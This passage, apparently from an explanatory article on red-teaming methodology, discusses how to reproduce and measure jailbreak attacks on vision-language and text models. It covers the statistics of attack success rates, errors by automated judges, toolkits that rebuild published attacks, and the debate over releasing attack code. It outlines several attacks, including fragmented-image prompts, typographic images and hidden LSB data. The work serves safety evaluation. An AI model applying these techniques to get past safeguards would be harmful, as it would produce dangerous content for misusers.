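Testing image attacks by hand is slow, so an informal reproduction may cover only a handful of requests. If an attack succeeds on a share *p̂* of *n* requests, a common formula for the 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Successes | Requests | Observed rate | 95% interval |
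|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 30 | 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

If an attack succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could be 15% or 55%. If it succeeds in eight, the rate could be 50% or 91%. Ten failures in a row don't show that the attack has stopped working.

Testing new requests would narrow the interval more than repeating the same ten. Fifty responses to ten requests show how the model responds to those ten, but they are weak evidence of how it responds to others. The interval also covers only chance variation in which requests the team tested, not a different model version or mistakes by the judge.

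### Errors by the judge

Early jailbreak studies often counted any response that didn't begin with a refusal phrase as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared existing automated methods with human judgments and found that they significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. This was partly because jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable as well as less likely to refuse, so it may agree to help and then give a useless answer. The team designed the StrongREJECT judge to agree more closely with people.

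StrongREJECT also makes mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 text responses that a version of StrongREJECT had classified as harmful. By the paper's counts, the human labels put only 1,437 of them (22%) in the harmful range, although the paper's text mistakenly gives the percentage as 78%. The paper also tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

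Judges are probably more accurate than this in ordinary use, because the sample left out every response that StrongREJECT had classified as safe. That removed the obvious refusals and kept the difficult cases. But an attack that makes many tries also tends to produce responses that are difficult to judge. The Best-of-N attack tried each request up to 10,000 times, and each try gave the judge another chance to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for such mistakes and the lowest afterwards.

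*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results. On two sets of text responses, StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% and 93.0% of the time, second only to a judge called JADES. Unlike the responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, these had not all passed through a judge first, which probably explains part of the difference.

JailbreakBench's judge did worse. In one of Mu's sets, people labelled 73 of the 330 responses as successful jailbreaks. The published scores imply that the judge counted 85 successes, 55 correctly and 30 wrongly, and missed 18 others. Its overall success rate would be 26%, close to the true 22%, even though more than a third of the successes it counted were wrong.

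Both studies cover only text. For images, *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge on 375 responses. Claude agreed with the majority of the human annotators on 91.7% of them. It wrongly flagged 8.9% of the safe responses and missed 7.9% of the unsafe ones.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how such errors affect a success rate. If the true rate is α, the judge recognises a share *h* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of failures, the measured rate will on average be

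*h*α + *f*(1 − α).

In the split-image check, the true rate was 64.0%, and the formula gives 0.921 × 0.640 + 0.089 × 0.360, or 62.1%, because the two kinds of error almost cancelled out. But if an attack succeeded 2% of the time, the same judge would give a measured rate of 10.6%, because there would be many more failures to mistake for successes. Repeated tries increase the overcount. If the model never complied and the judge's errors were independent, the attack would still appear to succeed on 37% of requests within five tries (1 − 0.911⁵). Errors on similar responses are probably correlated, so the apparent rate would be lower than that.

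A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores every model, because the judge may make different mistakes on different models. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. It reports compliance rates of 60% and 46%, because it mislabels more refusals as compliance for the first model and misses more compliance for the second. Some real judges have mistaken Claude 2.1's way of declining requests for compliance more often than they did with other models. The human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* also found many refusals labelled as compliance and few mistakes in the other direction.

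Adding more judges isn't a reliable remedy. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The three judges Azulay and colleagues used for their visual attacks usually agreed, but that doesn't show they were accurate. Having people label a sample of responses for each model and each attack is a better check.

### Published jailbreaks that other teams rebuilt

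The largest attempt to reproduce published jailbreaks covers text attacks. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working programs, in an average of 28 minutes each. One agent planned the program from the paper, another wrote it, and a third checked it against the plan. The team then ran each program, using the original test set, target model and judge where possible.

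The resulting success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual rates typically differed by 5.7 points in either direction, and six attacks differed by more than 10. The differences ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it.

The procedure somewhat favoured agreement with the published rates. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it, and the team kept the fix unless it made the result worse. The team did not do this for attacks that did better than expected. This step reduced the average shortfall for six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the overall average would have been one or two points below the published rates, which is still close.

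A second problem is that some rebuilt attacks differed slightly from the originals. For example, the one that gained 20 points retried more persistently than the original. Using the same judge as the original also repeats that judge's mistakes. The study is good evidence that other teams can reproduce most of the published success rates for these attacks, but not that the answers were as harmful as the judges rated them.

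Fang and colleagues name image jailbreaks as future work, but two other toolkits include them. OpenRT (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 37 attacks in one program, and OmniSafeBench-MM (Jia and colleagues) contains rebuilt versions of 13 image attacks. The table gives each team's attack success rates, in percent, against Gemini 2.5 Flash for the eight image attacks that both toolkits include.

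| Attack | OpenRT | OmniSafeBench-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Modal Linkage | 98.0 | 50.7 |
| SI-Attack | 82.5 | 16.7 |
| HIMRD | 70.0 | 30.6 |
| JOOD | 61.5 | 21.4 |
| CS-DJ | 39.5 | 32.0 |
| HADES | 29.5 | 24.5 |
| MM-SafetyBench's attack | 16.0 | 24.2 |
| FigStep | 12.0 | 15.8 |

The same attacks were the most and least successful in both toolkits, but the reported success rates differ by up to 66 points. The two teams used different requests, judges and definitions of success. OpenRT counted an attack as successful only if its judge gave the response the top score of 5, while Jia's team scored harmfulness, relevance and detail separately. OpenRT also lists the "thinking" version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the teams may have tested different versions of the model. Because of these differences, nobody can tell whether either team rebuilt an attack incorrectly.

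Neither results table lists the original papers' rates alongside the new ones. Multi-Modal Linkage succeeded on 97.6% of SafeBench requests with GPT-4o in its developers' tests, and on 56.6% of a different set of requests in Jia's. Jia's team also rebuilt two optimised-image attacks by Niu and colleagues, who had used a much looser definition of success. Under the stricter rule, these attacks succeeded 15.4% and 24.5% of the time on the open model MiniGPT-4. Jia and colleagues attribute such low rates mainly to answers that lacked detail. The new tests used different requests and a different judge as well as a different program, so they are retests of the idea rather than reproductions.

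### Withdrawn models

Outsiders can reproduce the Implicit Jailbreak Attack's results on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro only while OpenAI and Google provide those models. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can only retest the attack on a successor.

Before planning a reproduction, a team should check the developer's list of retired models for the dated version that the attack targeted, because a model's name doesn't show whether that version is still available. The Implicit Jailbreak Attack and Odysseus targeted different versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI could withdraw either one and still offer a model under that name. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excludes closed models partly because developers often update or withdraw them without notice.

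The model used as the judge can also become unavailable. Cui and colleagues, who trained a model to attack other models with images, used GPT-4o both as a target and as the judge. If OpenAI withdrew that version, nobody could repeat the attack on it or the scoring of the other targets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes experiments with a safer choice of judge, the open model Llama Guard, which was used because it had the lowest rate of false positives on 100 human-labelled examples and because anyone can run the same copy later.

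Retesting an attack on a newer model helps people choosing a current model, but it can't show whether the original claim was true. If the Implicit Jailbreak Attack failed on a successor to GPT-4o, OpenAI might have improved its safety training, or the model might never have read the hidden data. If the attack succeeded, the new model might be relying on the encoded copy in the typed text.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, another of the attack's targets, is better suited to reproduction because its weights are public. A team could control the tools and the resizing, and run the missing comparison with unaltered pictures. The comparison would show whether the attack on Qwen depends on the picture, but not whether the attack on GPT-4o did.

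### Automated scans

Scanners such as garak, the source of most of AVID's 2026 reports, automate this kind of retest. OpenRT applies the same approach to images and includes FigStep.

A program can automate a typographic test by drawing each request from a list as text in a picture and sending the picture to the model with a fixed typed message. A judge scores each response, and the program calculates the share of responses that score above the passing score. OpenRT reads its settings from a configuration file and saves the prompts, pictures and responses, so another team can repeat the run or score the same responses with a different judge.

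Automation can also introduce errors. If an OpenRT attack stops because of a software or network error, the program records it as a failed attack. Many connection problems would therefore make a model look safer than it is, unless somebody read the error log. OpenRT's optional quick judge, which searches for refusal phrases, has the same weakness as the early studies.

The choice of attacks matters even more. In OpenRT's tests against Claude Haiku 4.5, FigStep succeeded on 1.5% of requests and Multi-Modal Linkage on 75.0%. A scanner that ran only simple typographic tests would have made this model look almost immune to image jailbreaks.

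### Harmless stand-ins

Promptfoo's *Semantic-Agnostic Multimodal Image Jailbreak* is a database entry on BVS, an attack on models that generate images. The attacker mixes fragments of a picture with neutral images and adds text that gets the model to reconstruct the forbidden idea and draw it. The entry gives two success rates for GPT-5, 98.21% from the BVS paper's abstract and 98.18% from its results table. The test had 110 requests, so 98.18% matches 108 successes, but 98.21% doesn't match any whole number of successes. The entry identifies the GPT-5 version only by the test date, 12 January 2026, and records no independent reproduction.

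Promptfoo advises anyone who retests BVS to replace the forbidden content with harmless stand-ins, and to measure both whether the model refuses and whether a filter catches the output. For example, a tester could write a system prompt that forbids drawing purple bicycles and set up an output filter that looks for them. The tester would first ask for a purple bicycle in words, to confirm that the model refuses, and then send the same request as fragments. If the model draws the bicycle, the fragments have bypassed the rule, and the tester can check whether the filter caught the image.

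This approach avoids producing dangerous or illegal material. It also avoids account suspensions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that providers often suspended accounts that had submitted harmful requests for judging.

However, an attack may get past a rule in a system prompt more easily than a refusal learned in safety training. A successful test with bicycles therefore doesn't show that the model would draw something it was trained to refuse. With an open model, a researcher could run a closer test by training a copy to refuse a harmless subject, so that the refusal comes from the weights.

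Stand-ins are most useful for testing whether the model can recover the request at all. A model that can't reconstruct a bicycle from fragments is unlikely to reconstruct a violent scene from fragments of the same kind. Likewise, a random string of letters can stand in for a harmful request hidden in LSB data.

### Whether to release attack code

Papers leave out details that matter, which is the best argument for releasing code. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five text attacks, first from the papers alone and then with the original code available. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one complicated attack, having the code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points. A team working only from that attack's paper might have wrongly concluded that the reported success rate was exaggerated.

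Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and that the code released with them often omits the calculation. They had to run new experiments because the saved results from earlier experiments were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

The argument against releasing reproduction code is that it also helps attackers. Fang and colleagues published their system while acknowledging that it could make misuse easier by reducing the work needed to run known jailbreaks at scale. OpenRT and OmniSafeBench-MM also released their code.

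Withholding code may offer less protection than it used to. Eight of the 30 attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* had no usable official code, but the agents rebuilt them with success rates averaging only about 4 points below the published ones. Complicated attacks lose more without code, as the five-attack experiment shows, but anyone with access to similar agents can probably rebuild a simple attack from a clear description. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment for image attacks, some of which also need substantial computing power.

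For hidden-image jailbreaks, publishing code also carries different risks from publishing finished images. FigStep's code helps an attacker very little, because anyone can put text in a picture. A universal adversarial image is more dangerous to publish than the program that made it, because using the image takes no skill. These images rarely work on other models, so they mainly endanger people who run the model they were made for. If that model is open, its developer can't update the copies people already have.

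Researchers can release most of what a reproduction needs without publishing a ready-made attack. The scoring code, settings, results of each attempt, human labels and control experiments reveal little that would help an attacker. Images with harmless hidden messages would let others check whether a model can read the hidden data, and the original images could go to the affected developer and to researchers who ask for them. Researchers have good reason to delay releasing the rest when an attack works on a current product and the developer has not yet had time to respond, but much less reason if a competent reader could rebuild the attack from the paper in an afternoon.
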